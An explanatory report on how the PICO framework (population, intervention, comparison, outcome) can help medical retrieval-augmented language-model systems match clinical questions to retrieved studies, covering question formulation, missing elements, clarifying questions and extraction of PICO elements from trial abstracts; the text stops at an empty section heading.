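# Using PICO to match clinical questions with the studies that language models retrieve

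## What PICO is and where language models use it

PICO is a framework for stating a clinical question in four parts: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. Doctors, medical librarians and people who write research reviews use it to define their questions and then search the medical literature for relevant studies. More recently, developers have begun to build PICO into systems in which a language model answers medical questions from documents retrieved by a search. The four parts provide a way to check whether a retrieved study can answer the user's question.

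PICO comes from evidence-based medicine, in which clinicians base decisions about individual patients on the best available research, their own expertise and the patient's values. Gordon Guyatt, David Sackett and others at McMaster University in Canada named the approach and developed its teaching methods in the early 1990s. It usually has five steps. The clinician turns an uncertainty into a question that research could answer, searches for evidence, judges whether it is sound, applies it to the patient, and then reviews how well this went. Clinicians use PICO in the first step, and it supplies the search terms for the second.

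For questions about treatment, the most valued type of single study is the randomized controlled trial (RCT), which assigns participants to treatments by chance. Neither doctors nor patients choose the treatment, so the groups start out alike on average, and researchers can attribute a later difference in outcome to the treatment. Systematic reviews rank a level above single studies. They collect and appraise all the research on one question by a method fixed in advance. The international organisation Cochrane is the best-known producer of such reviews.

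### The well-built question

*The Well-built Clinical Question* (Richardson, Wilson and colleagues, 1995) made the four parts of PICO standard. It is written for practising doctors and starts from ordinary cases. In one, a 19-year-old woman has acute sinusitis, and her doctor has just heard of treating it with three days of antibiotics rather than the usual ten and must decide whether to try the shorter course.

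Richardson and colleagues say a well-built question is directly relevant to the problem at hand and phrased so that it is easy to search for a precise answer. To achieve both, the clinician has to spell out four parts: the patient or problem, the intervention or exposure, the comparison "when relevant", and the clinical outcomes of interest. The sinusitis case then becomes a question about whether, in adults with acute maxillary sinusitis, a three-day course of a named antibiotic cures as many patients as a ten-day course, with fewer adverse effects and lower costs. The rebuilt question includes a drug and a measure of success, which the doctor's hunch lacked. Richardson and colleagues credited the four-part scheme to a 1993 article by Oxman, Sackett and Guyatt. Their text doesn't use the acronym PICO, which came into use later.

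PICO has since become by far the most widely used model for formulating clinical questions, according to Eriksen and Frandsen (2018) in *The impact of patient, intervention, comparison, outcome (PICO) as a search strategy*. They note that it centres on treatment and that people can adapt it to diagnosis or prognosis, but that it suits other kinds of clinical question less well. In *Evidence Based Medicine*, a library guide from the Mount Sinai medical school, the "intervention" in a question about diagnosis is a test and the comparison is the current reference test, while a question about prognosis may have no comparison.

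### The four elements of one question

The example throughout is this question: in patients with type 2 diabetes and moderate renal impairment, do SGLT2 inhibitors reduce cardiovascular events more than DPP-4 inhibitors do? An element is any one of the four PICO parts of a question or study.

- **Population:** patients who have type 2 diabetes and whose kidneys have also lost a substantial part of their filtering capacity.
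- **Intervention:** SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that lower blood sugar by making the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine.
- **Comparison:** DPP-4 inhibitors, drugs that lower blood sugar by prolonging the action of gut hormones that stimulate the release of insulin.
- **Outcome:** cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes.

The question about SGLT2 inhibitors is the first of 45 in *Appendix B. List of PICO Questions*, which accompanies a comparison of chatbots with medical librarians. For that study, *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*, Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2026) could not put their hospital's own clinical questions into public chatbots because those questions were proprietary. So in November 2024 they had three chatbots write new ones in PICO format, and an information scientist with medical training checked that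 each made medical sense. ChatGPT wrote the SGLT2 question. It is more complete than most questions from a working clinic, which often lack one or more PICO elements, as Blasingame and colleagues acknowledge.

Changing a single element produces a different question. If the comparison is a placebo instead of the DPP-4 inhibitor, a trial shows whether SGLT2 inhibitors have any benefit, which is of limited help to a doctor choosing between the two drugs. If the outcome is blood sugar instead of cardiovascular events, the trial measures a laboratory value, which a drug can improve without preventing a heart attack. For this reason, the Mount Sinai guide recommends clinically important outcomes over laboratory markers.

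The guide also warns against defining the population too narrowly. For a 73-year-old woman, "women in their 70s" is a poor choice because researchers are very unlikely to study that group alone. "Older adults" or "post-menopausal women" is more likely to find something. A usable element is therefore a compromise between describing the patient exactly and matching studies that researchers might have done. The four elements don't cover how well a study was conducted, so a badly run trial can match a question on all four.

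### How a language model comes to read a study

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, including answers to questions. Its stored knowledge is fixed after training. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, list the consequences: this knowledge may be incomplete, wrong or out of date; the model tends to invent an answer when it lacks one; and it cannot point to the passage that supports a correct answer. Each of these defects is serious in medicine, where new trials keep appearing and doctors need to see the source.

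The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds documents and a language model answers from them.

Before anyone asks anything, the system splits its documents into chunks of a manageable size, often a fixed number of words with some overlap. A second, smaller model then turns each chunk into an embedding: a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. When a question arrives, the system computes an embedding for it too and compares that with the stored ones. A common measure is the cosine similarity of the question's vector *q* and the chunk's vector *d*:

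similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The value approaches 1 as the two vectors get closer to pointing in the same direction. The system ranks the chunks by this value and places the top few (sixteen, say) in the prompt, the text that the language model processes before it writes. The model then uses the question and those chunks to write its answer.

Embeddings are useful because they can match texts that are worded differently but related in meaning. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026), which describes a system for finding clinical evidence, gives an example from diabetes. The embedding of a query about "glycaemic control" is close to that of an abstract about "HbA1c reduction". HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. A method based on shared words would find no overlap between the two phrases.

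Newer systems are often agentic, meaning that the language model controls whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. It can therefore search again if the first results are poor. Tang and colleagues write that "retrieval returns candidates, not answers", so the results of each search still need to be judged.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how good a set of candidates is. Precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant. Recall, which librarians also call sensitivity, is the share of relevant items that the search retrieved. Suppose a database holds 10 studies that answer the question about SGLT2 inhibitors, and a search returns 20 studies, including 5 of those 10. Precision is 5/20, or 25%, and recall is 5/10, or 50%. If the searcher loosens the terms and gets 100 studies, including 9 of the 10, recall rises to 90% but precision falls to 9%.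 Raising one generally lowers the other, and Eriksen and Frandsen conclude that one should judge a search only by both together.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) made the most careful measurement of medical RAG so far in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They took 200 queries, half of them real questions from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They broke an expert answer to each query into "must-have statements", the individual facts that an adequate answer needs. A standard medical retriever fetched 16 passages per query, and medical experts judged whether each passage contained information needed for at least one must-have statement.

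Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, or between three and four of the sixteen retrieved for each query. For 31% of the queries, none of the sixteen was relevant. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements, a measure roughly equivalent to recall. Fetching more passages raised coverage slowly and lowered precision.

These numbers show that most passages ranked highly for a medical query do not help answer it. They do not isolate the role of PICO, because the experts looked for needed facts and did not compare populations or comparators. Some of the misses may also reflect gaps in the document collection rather than bad ranking.

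### Why a similar topic is not enough

The difficulty is that similarity of topic does not show that a study answers the question. Take three imaginary trials:

| Trial | Population | Intervention | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Type 2 diabetes, moderate renal impairment | SGLT2 inhibitor | Placebo | Cardiovascular events |
| B | Type 2 diabetes, normal kidneys | SGLT2 inhibitor | DPP-4 inhibitor | Cardiovascular events |
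| C | Type 2 diabetes, moderate renal impairment | SGLT2 inhibitor | DPP-4 inhibitor | Blood sugar |

Each of the three studies differs from the running question in exactly one PICO element. Their abstracts would all use the right vocabulary, and an embedding search would probably rank all three near the top. Yet none of them directly compares the two drug classes on cardiovascular events in patients with impaired kidneys. A reader who knows the field sees this in seconds, but the similarity score is a single number for the whole text, so it does not show separately whether the comparator matches.

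Part of the cause is how developers train retrievers. *LUCid* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, reports that in widely used training data the passages marked as relevant are nearly always close to the query in meaning, so retrievers learn to treat similarity as relevance. The benchmark tests them on material that matters to the user's situation but is not similar in topic, and stronger retrievers degrade on it much as weaker ones do. The medical problem is the reverse, because the retrieved material is on the right topic but does not apply, and the benchmark's setting is not clinical. I still expect medical retrievers to confuse similarity with relevance, because that tendency comes from the training data and not from the subject.

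Splitting documents into chunks makes this problem worse. Tang and colleagues observe that a fixed window can cut a text off mid-thought, so that the chunk's embedding represents only a fragment. A trial report may give the participants' kidney function in the methods section and the number of heart attacks several pages later. If the language model receives a chunk with the result but not the population, nothing in that chunk may show that the result concerns different patients from those in the clinical question.

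### Three places for PICO

Developers can bring the four elements in at the query, in the index of studies, or in a check before the model answers.

A system can use PICO to rewrite the user's query before searching. *PICOs-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to restate a patient's question in professional terms and extract the PICO elements, then searches with those instead of the original question. In one example, a user asks about a four-year-old nephew whose nose is often blocked. The ordinary search returned the record of a 69-year-old man with heart disease. The PICO search returned guidance on sinusitis and the case of a 15-year-old boy with a mass in his nose. These results were on the right topic, but the boy was eleven years older than the nephew and had a different disease. This is a single example selected for the paper. Rewriting the query changes what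 the system searches for, but the system still ranks results by similarity.

The same limit applies to the system in *Too much evidence, too little time*. It sends several PICO queries to PubMed, the main public database of medical abstracts, then re-ranks the results against one long text that combines those queries with the case details, which merges the four elements into a single vector again. *Integrating PICO principles into generative artificial intelligence prompt engineering* (Robinson, Bontekoe and Muellenbach, 2025) proposes a simpler version in which librarians use the framework to write their own prompts.

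Putting PICO in the index means labelling the studies themselves, so that a search for DPP-4 inhibitors as the comparison finds only studies that used them as the comparison. In 2010, *Combining classifiers for robust PICO element detection* noted that searching by element requires a search engine that has already detected and indexed the elements, and that no system was known to have done this. Cochrane has since taken this on for its own reviews. *Annotating Cochrane systematic reviews of interventions*, by Beecher, Friesen and colleagues, describes labelling them with terms from standard medical vocabularies, so two reviews can carry the same label even if their authors used different names for a drug. According to Cochrane's guide to the resulting PICO search, over 4,500 reviews have been labelled this way. The wider literature is far larger and keeps growing, so researchers now use language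 models to extract the elements automatically, as in *Advancing Evidence-Based Medicine for Population, Intervention, Comparison, and Outcome Element Recognition*.

The check comes after the search and before the answer. *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* describes a tool for systematic reviewers that runs on the language model GPT-4. Researchers first define the PICO elements and the type of study they want. The tool then extracts the corresponding elements from each article, compares the two sets, and accepts or rejects the article with a stated reason such as "wrong population". Its makers built it for screening articles, not for RAG, but a RAG system could make the same comparison before answering. It would reject trial A for its comparison, trial B for its population and trial C for its outcome.

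It is less obvious that the check should exclude all three trials. If no trial matches the question on every element, a strict check leaves the model with no trials to use, and a doctor might reasonably prefer trial B, with a warning, to no answer. A check therefore needs a standard for directness, which is how closely a study's elements match those of the question.

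## Turning a user's question into PICO elements

To judge how directly a study bears on a question, a reviewer needs the question's PICO elements in enough detail to compare them with the study's. Users seldom supply these elements, so a person or a program has to work them out from a short, loosely worded message. If they get an element wrong, both the search and the check of how directly the studies apply will start from the wrong question.

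### What each element has to specify

The population element includes the patients' age, the severity of their disease and any coexisting disease, as well as the disease itself. Children and very old patients may respond differently to a drug, a treatment for advanced disease may do little for mild disease, and a coexisting disease can change both benefit and risk. In the running question, the coexisting disease is kidney damage, and "moderate" gives its severity. Doctors usually grade kidney damage by the estimated glomerular filtration rate, which is how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Moderate impairment commonly means a value between 30 and 59, compared with about 100 in a healthy young adult. A search for only "renal impairment" also retrieves studies of patients on dialysis.

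For the intervention, the searcher needs the drug or class, and often the dose, route and length of treatment. In the sinusitis case of Richardson and colleagues, the question is entirely about length of treatment. Route matters for steroids in asthma because patients can inhale or swallow them, but not for this report's running question, since SGLT2 inhibitors and DPP-4 inhibitors are both tablets.

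The comparison can be a placebo, usual care or another drug. Usual care is the hardest of these to define because it differs between countries and changes over the years.

An outcome needs a measure and a time. Trials often define "cardiovascular events" as cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes combined, and some also include hospital admissions for heart failure. A drug might reduce those admissions but not strokes, so the definition can determine the result. The length of follow-up can too, because a difference that appears after four years may not be detectable at six months.

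Sorting facts into elements takes some judgement because some facts can fit more than one. Huang, Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *PICO as a Knowledge Representation for Clinical Questions*, found that age, sex and medical history always belonged to the population, but that a drug could belong to different elements. Hormone replacement therapy is an intervention if the doctor is thinking of prescribing it, and part of the population if the patient already takes it. Metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, raises the same problem in the running question because many patients in the trials take it alongside the drug under test.

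### From a vague question to the running question

Suppose a user types "are the new diabetes drugs good for the heart?" To get from there to the running question, someone has to make these choices:

| Words in the vague question | Choice made | Other possible choices |
|---|---|---|
| "diabetes" | Type 2 diabetes | Type 1 diabetes, diabetes in pregnancy |
| (none) | Moderate renal impairment | Normal kidneys, dialysis |
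| "the new drugs" | SGLT2 inhibitors | GLP-1 receptor agonists (another recent class), DPP-4 inhibitors |
| "good" | Better than DPP-4 inhibitors | Better than placebo, better than usual care |
| "for the heart" | Fewer cardiovascular events | Fewer admissions for heart failure, lower blood pressure |
| (none) | Dose and length of follow-up left open | One dose, a fixed number of years |

The third row is awkward because DPP-4 inhibitors reached the market only a few years before SGLT2 inhibitors. Some users would count them among the new drugs, and the phrase would then cover both sides of the comparison. The last row deliberately leaves the dose and follow-up open, because specifying a single dose and a fixed follow-up would exclude most of the trials that could help.

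Some of these choices interpret the user's words, and others add facts that the user never gave. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, where the user's intent is unclear, from underspecified ones, where the intent is clear but information about the case is missing. "The new drugs" is ambiguous, and a model might guess its meaning from the rest of the conversation. The state of the patient's kidneys is missing information, which a model can't supply by interpreting the user's words better.

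### How often elements are missing

Huang and colleagues examined how well PICO represents doctors' real questions. They chose 59 typical primary care questions, rather than a random sample, from two online sources. Of these, 25 were about therapy, 15 about diagnosis, 12 about causes and 7 about prognosis. Two of the researchers, one trained in library science and one in medicine, independently sorted each question into PICO elements, then reconciled their results with guidance from the third.

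Only two of the 59 questions had all four elements. The comparison was missing most often, appearing in just three questions, while outcomes appeared in 27. Only 22 questions had both an intervention and an outcome, which Huang and colleagues treated as the sign of a structurally complete question. The sample is small, hand-picked and twenty years old, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But comparisons were so rare that a better sample would probably show a shortage of them too.

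Patients also leave out a great deal. According to *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), their questions tend to be short and open-ended and to lack critical clinical context, whereas exam questions include everything necessary. One reason is that people don't always know which details are important, according to *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real conversations with chatbots. One patient asked how to lower a laboratory value and mentioned only later that a clinician had said the value was genetic and not something to act on.

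Sometimes an element is empty because the user is asking for it. Eight of the 25 therapy questions in the 2006 sample resembled "What is the best treatment for analgesic rebound headaches?", where the doctor wants to find out the intervention. Software that fills in a particular drug would search for the answer to a much narrower question. A system therefore has to record whether the user left an element out or is asking for it.

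### Leaving it open, filling it in or asking

When an element really is missing, the system can search without it. If the example question has no comparison, the search returns trials of SGLT2 inhibitors against placebo, usual care or any other drug. Recall stays high, but precision falls. The results are still usable if the model reports each comparison separately, with one finding against placebo and another against DPP-4 inhibitors.

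Trip Database, a search engine for clinical evidence, tells users that not every search needs every PICO element, but that adding a comparison or an outcome can greatly sharpen the results. In its example, a search for "asthma treatment" returns thousands of scattered documents, while a search narrowed to children, inhaled corticosteroids, leukotriene antagonists and exacerbations returns 265. The company also reports that limited answers from AskTrip, its question-answering service, are often caused by vague questions rather than a lack of evidence, though it gives no count.

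The model can also fill in a missing element with a default, which is quick, but the user may not notice. Suppose a doctor choosing between SGLT2 inhibitors and DPP-4 inhibitors asks whether SGLT2 inhibitors reduce cardiovascular events in patients with type 2 diabetes and moderate renal impairment, without naming the alternative. The model assumes placebo, which is sensible because the large cardiovascular trials of these drugs used placebo. It finds trial A from the earlier table of imaginary trials and answers yes. The answer may be accurate, but it contains nothing about DPP-4 inhibitors, and the doctor may still take it as a reason to prefer the SGLT2 inhibitor. With other defaults, the model would find trial B if it assumed normal kidneys, or trial C if it took "works" to mean "lowers blood sugar".

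*ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tested language models on clinical scoring systems, in which a patient gets points for each risk factor, with some of the facts removed. The models tended to assume plausible values for the missing facts without considering less likely ones. As a result, they sometimes reached a conclusion too early and sometimes declined to answer when the remaining facts were enough, even though they could explain the scoring rules correctly.

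Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) point out in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* that rewriting a query cannot recover missing information. When the language model in Sun and colleagues' system expands a patient's question, any detail it adds that the patient did not give is a default assumption.

Stating a default is much safer than applying it silently, because a doctor who reads "compared with placebo" at the start of an answer can object. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, takes roughly this approach. Its prompt instructs the model to ask focused questions when missing information could change the answer, state its assumptions, and check the request for mistaken premises. All four models tested scored higher with the prompt than without it on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of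 clinical requests, and the gain remained after adjusting for answer length. Since the prompt combines several instructions, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from handling missing facts.

### Whether models ask

By default, the models in the 2025 and early 2026 experiments rarely asked clarifying questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no special instructions, and with a version of it that the researchers had trained to seek context. In the conversations that participants shared, the ordinary model's first reply contained no question in 90.1% of cases, while the trained version asked a specific clarifying question in 87.7%.

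Participants found the trained version more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which version to use in future. These opinions don't measure whether the answers were right. The trained version also had a different screen layout, with its questions in one column and its answer in another. This was because in an earlier round with 11 participants, the questions came inside or after long answers and almost nobody answered them, including one participant who thought they were rhetorical.

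Retrieval seems to make models even less inclined to ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 general knowledge questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models typically recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply had to answer, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so in only about 5% of replies to ambiguous questions. Adding retrieved passages lowered the rate further. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old and the questions were not medical, so the figures may not hold for a current clinical system. But the pattern is worrying for RAG, where the model always has passages from which it can easily draw a plausible answer.

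Asking the user follow-up questions can greatly improve the answer. Abbasian and colleagues placed a program between the user and the chatbot that identifies which diagnoses fit the symptoms so far, asks a few questions to distinguish between them, and passes the answers on. They tested it with five models on 1,034 cases in which they had withheld some symptoms. With the extra questions, the models' first choice was exactly the right diagnosis in 57.7 to 71.1% of cases, compared with at most 11.0% when the models answered directly or rephrased the query first.

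That gap overstates the everyday benefit of asking questions. The researchers built the cases so that the missing facts could be recovered only by asking a question, and the direct answers scored below the 29% that always guessing viral sinusitis would have achieved on this measure. In a second test, on whether a food was safe for a particular patient, the gains were mostly small. GPT-5.5's accuracy, for example, rose from 88.3% to 89.3%.

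Asking about everything doesn't solve the problem either. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic cases, showing each case with 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its evidence. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 combinations of case and evidence level, they did not all choose the same action. Even with all the evidence, Qwen asked for more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. The facts Qwen chose to ask for seemed to make it more likely to commit to a diagnosis than randomly picked facts did, but they did not reliably make it right more often.

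What a system needs is a rule for when a missing fact matters. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, supply one for scoring systems. Let θ be the score at which a patient counts as high risk. Give every missing item its lowest possible value to get the total S_min, then its highest to get S_max. The available facts settle the matter if

S_min ≥ θ or S_max < θ

and otherwise something more has to be known. Their example is a stroke risk score with a threshold of 2. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so the other items cannot change the verdict. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are unknown, could score anything from 1 to 4.

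The same reasoning applies to PICO, though less exactly. The system can try the plausible values of a missing element and see whether the answer changes. For the running question, the route would not change the answer, so there is no reason to ask about it, but the comparison or kidney function could. If there are only a few alternatives, the system can cover them all in one answer instead of asking. It is better to ask when there are many, or when a wrong guess could harm the patient. A doctor can usually answer straight away, but a patient may not know the result of a kidney test, in which case the system has to rely on a stated assumption.

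Watanabe and colleagues also found that models are poor at judging whether they have enough information. They showed each model two incomplete cases and asked which one contained enough facts to settle the score. Then they added a relevant fact to the other case that still left it insufficient. At the highest reasoning setting tested, the error rate of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 12.5% to 23.3%, and that of GPT-5.5 from 1.7% to 5.0%. The models were treating more detail as a sign that they had enough information. A clinical question with three well-described elements and no comparison could plausibly cause the same error, though the experiment did not test such questions.

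### Questions about diagnosis, prognosis and cause

Therapy questions fitted PICO best in the 2006 evaluation. Both an intervention and an outcome appeared in 16 of the 25 therapy questions, compared with 5 of 15 diagnosis questions, 1 of 7 prognosis questions, and none of the 12 questions about causes.

In questions about diagnosis, the P has to hold both the patient's symptoms and the disease the doctor suspects, so Huang and colleagues recommended splitting it in two. Questions about prognosis, such as what to expect with acute low back pain, mostly contain a disease and an unknown outcome, with nothing to compare. Questions about causes fit PICO even less well, because the nearest slot for a cause is the intervention, which is normally something a doctor does about a disease. Once a system has reduced a question to "problem: low magnesium, intervention: unknown", nobody can tell whether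 the user wanted a treatment or a cause. The system can avoid this ambiguity by recording the type of question along with its elements.

Other information lost in converting a question to PICO is harder to recover. One doctor in the sample asked whether a class of antidepressants causes suicidal behaviour, or whether the people most at risk are also the most likely to be taking those drugs. PICO's four elements cannot express that distinction. PICO also has no element for a part of the body, so "good for the heart" has to be restated as an outcome.

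How much this matters depends on what people ask. On 15 October 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published a study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues of OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. The study covers 952,008 US clinicians and about 271 million questions from January 2024 to June 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Jeannot's *OpenEvidence* (2026) gives the shares of questions about treatment and diagnosis as 33.1% and 13.9%. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* gives the same figure for diagnosis but describes it as a share of all queries, while Nonalgorithmic describes the treatment and diagnosis figures as shares of physicians' questions.

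Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the study, and OpenEvidence employed three of the authors. The JAMA Network also licenses content to OpenEvidence, as Jeannot points out. A language model sorted the questions into categories, so the decimals are more precise than the method supports.

On these figures, about a third of questions are of the type that suits PICO best. Even a question about managing a patient may have no comparison. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) released 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. Treatments and their toxicity were the largest theme. One physician asked which routine laboratory tests patients need every year after weight-loss surgery. That question has a population and, loosely, an intervention,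 but no comparison or stated outcome. A clinical guideline would answer it better than a trial.

Researchers have devised many variants of PICO for such needs. Four common ones are:

| Variant | Change from PICO | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PECO | Exposure replaces intervention | In adults with type 2 diabetes, does smoking raise the risk of kidney failure compared with not smoking? |
| PICOT | Adds time | The running question, with events counted over three years |
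| PICOS | Adds study design | The running question, limited to randomized controlled trials |
| SPIDER | Sample, phenomenon of interest, design, evaluation, research type | In interviews, how do patients with diabetes and kidney disease describe taking many drugs? |

PECO suits questions about causes better because it replaces the intervention with an exposure, such as smoking. SPIDER is for qualitative research, which may have no intervention or measured outcome. None of the four frameworks separates symptoms from suspected disease, so diagnostic questions still fit poorly. *Analysis of queries sent to PubMed at the point of care*, a study in a teaching hospital, finds that questions about costs, genetics and physiology are also hard to translate into PICO. It concludes that a version for every kind of question would be impractical, and suggests breaking any question into its main concepts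 instead.

### The objection that PICO distorts questions

In August 2025 a reader of the Trip Database blog complained that many people force their clinical question into PICO, often with disappointing results, because they consider it the gold standard or know no other framework. The blog's author accepted the point but remarked that PICO was "surprisingly popular". The author also described an alternative, AskTrip, which automatically turns a question in ordinary language into a search.

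*A comparison of patient, intervention, comparison, outcome (PICO)*, a randomized trial comparing PICO with another framework for students, notes that earlier studies had not consistently shown that PICO improves questions, search skills or search results. Eriksen and Frandsen's review found only three studies of PICO's effect on searching, and none showed a benefit.

Huang and colleagues recognised most of these difficulties but still favoured PICO because doctors' questions usually lack the parts of a well-formed query. That is a good reason to use PICO as a checklist, but a weaker reason to require all four elements, which is what the reader is objecting to. If a free-text question lacks a comparison, the software still has to choose one or search without it. If the system shows the user its PICO elements, including any left empty, the user can correct a wrong guess, and a question about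 prognosis can go ahead without a comparison.

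## Identifying the PICO elements of a study

To compare a study with a question, a system needs the PICO elements of both. Researchers rarely list the four elements separately in an abstract, and they often call a drug by its name in one sentence and by initials in the next. The system therefore has to find the phrases that state each element, map them to standard medical terms, and link each result to the two treatments it compares and the outcome it measures.

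### The three steps on one trial

A trial of treatments for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that causes ulcers, can illustrate all three. The error examples in *Advancing Evidence-Based Medicine for Population, Intervention, Comparison, and Outcome Element Recognition* (Hao, Duan and Wang, 2026) include two sentences that appear to come from the trial's abstract. According to the first, 99 infected patients received two antibiotics and either lansoprazole or ranitidine, which both reduce stomach acid. The second gives cure rates of 88% in the "LCM group" and 92% in the "RCM group".

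The table lists most of the phrases that human annotators marked in these sentences. The standard terms are from MeSH, the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index medical articles.

| Phrase | Element | Standard term |
|---|---|---|
| "99" | Population (sample size) | None |
| "H. pylori infection" | Population | Helicobacter Infections |
| "lansoprazole" | Intervention or comparison | Lansoprazole |
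| "ranitidine" | Intervention or comparison | Ranitidine |
| "clarithromycin (CAM)" | Part of both treatments | Clarithromycin |
| "metrinidazole (MTZ)" | Part of both treatments | Metronidazole |
| "cure rate of H. pylori infection" | Outcome | Treatment Outcome (much broader) |

Standard terms let a search find trials that use different words for the same thing, but mapping a text's words to those terms can fail for trivial reasons. For example, the text misspells metronidazole, so a program that looks up exact spellings would miss it.

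In the third step, the system must identify "LCM" as lansoprazole plus the two antibiotics and "RCM" as ranitidine plus the same two. It can then record that, in patients with *H. pylori* infection, the lansoprazole combination cured 88% and the ranitidine combination 92%. If it swaps the two cure rates, the record will wrongly show a higher rate for the lansoprazole combination, even though every phrase and standard term is correct.

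In a study comparing ranitidine with lansoprazole, either drug can be the intervention, depending on the clinical question. A doctor considering ranitidine would treat lansoprazole as the comparison, and another doctor might do the reverse. It is therefore safer to store the two treatments as a pair and assign their roles when a question arrives.

### Several arms and several outcomes

An arm is a group of participants who receive the same treatment. A trial with *k* arms and *m* outcomes has this many possible comparisons between two arms on one outcome:

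*m* × *k*(*k* − 1) / 2

The *H. pylori* trial has two arms, so it has one comparison for each outcome. A trial with four arms and five outcomes has 30 pairwise comparisons, and its abstract will usually report only a few.

A trial might assign patients with type 2 diabetes and moderate renal impairment to an SGLT2 inhibitor, a DPP-4 inhibitor or placebo. Its abstract might compare all three arms on blood sugar but report cardiovascular events only for the SGLT2 inhibitor against placebo. A plain list of the trial's elements would include the patients, both drug classes and the cardiovascular events in the running question, so the trial would look like a perfect match even though its abstract doesn't contain the answer. A system can detect the mismatch only if it has linked each result to the treatments being compared.

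### Scoring an extraction

Researchers usually score extraction by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here, precision and recall apply to the phrases or sentences that a model picks out, rather than to retrieved studies. F1, their harmonic mean, is close to the lower of the two when they differ greatly. In one test by Hao and colleagues, a model had 85.2% precision but only 14.3% recall in recognising sentences about interventions. The ordinary average is almost 50%, but F1 is 24.5%.

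The score also depends on what counts as correct. Under exact matching, the extracted phrase must have the same first and last word as the reference phrase. Partial matching accepts some overlap, and word-level scoring gives credit for each word separately. Suppose an abstract describes its population as "312 adults aged 40 to 75 years with inadequately controlled type 2 diabetes without renal impairment", which is 16 words long:

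| What the model extracts | Exact match | Any overlap | Word-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole phrase | Correct | Correct | 100% |
| All but "312" | Wrong | Correct | 97% |
| All but "without renal impairment" | Wrong | Correct | 90% |

In the last row, all 13 extracted words are right, so precision is 100%, and recall is 13/16, or 81%. The F1 is high, at 90%, even though the model left out the words that rule the trial out as a direct match for patients with moderate renal impairment. Exact matching penalises this omission, but it penalises the missing "312" just as heavily. None of these scores measures how much the missing words matter to the clinical question.

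The mapping step can also introduce errors. A program that only looks for known terms would find "renal impairment" in "without renal impairment" and label the trial with a condition it excluded.

### EBM-NLP and the problem of labels

Much of the research on extraction uses EBM-NLP, a collection of about 5,000 abstracts of randomized controlled trials, mainly on cardiovascular disease, cancer and autism. Nye, Yang and colleagues describe how they built it in *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (2018). They paid online workers to highlight the phrases for each element. At least three workers marked each abstract, and the researchers combined their marks statistically. People with medical training also marked 200 of these abstracts, which the researchers set aside for testing.

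Nye and colleagues put interventions and comparisons into a single category. Their finer labels identify a placebo as a control, but an active comparator such as a DPP-4 inhibitor would probably be labelled only as a drug. They also asked workers to group repeated mentions, because a list of every drug name in an abstract doesn't show how many different treatments the trial had. Their simple baseline program grouped mentions poorly, with an F1 of 45% for interventions and 12% for outcomes.

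*Not so weak PICO* (Dhrangadhariya, 2023) points out that even trained people disagree about where a phrase begins and ends. Two medical students who marked the EBM-NLP test abstracts had agreement scores of 0.71 for populations, 0.69 for interventions and 0.62 for outcomes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best 2018 model had word-level F1 scores of 71%, 65% and 63% on the same three elements.

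Outcomes have since received the most attention. In *EvidenceOutcomes*, Zhou, Newbury and colleagues (2025) relabelled the outcomes in 140 EBM-NLP abstracts and labelled 500 more abstracts. They objected, among other things, that the old rules left out words like "reduced", which can convey the finding. In the 140 relabelled abstracts, 606 outcomes appeared in both the old and new labels, 650 only in the new and 695 only in the old.

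This disagreement has a large effect on F1 scores. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on their own labels. It scored 69% under exact matching and 76% at word level against those labels, but 26% and 34% against the old labels for the same abstracts. A low F1 score therefore doesn't always mean that the model misunderstood the trial, because the score measures agreement with one set of labelling rules.

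### Trialstreamer and Cochrane

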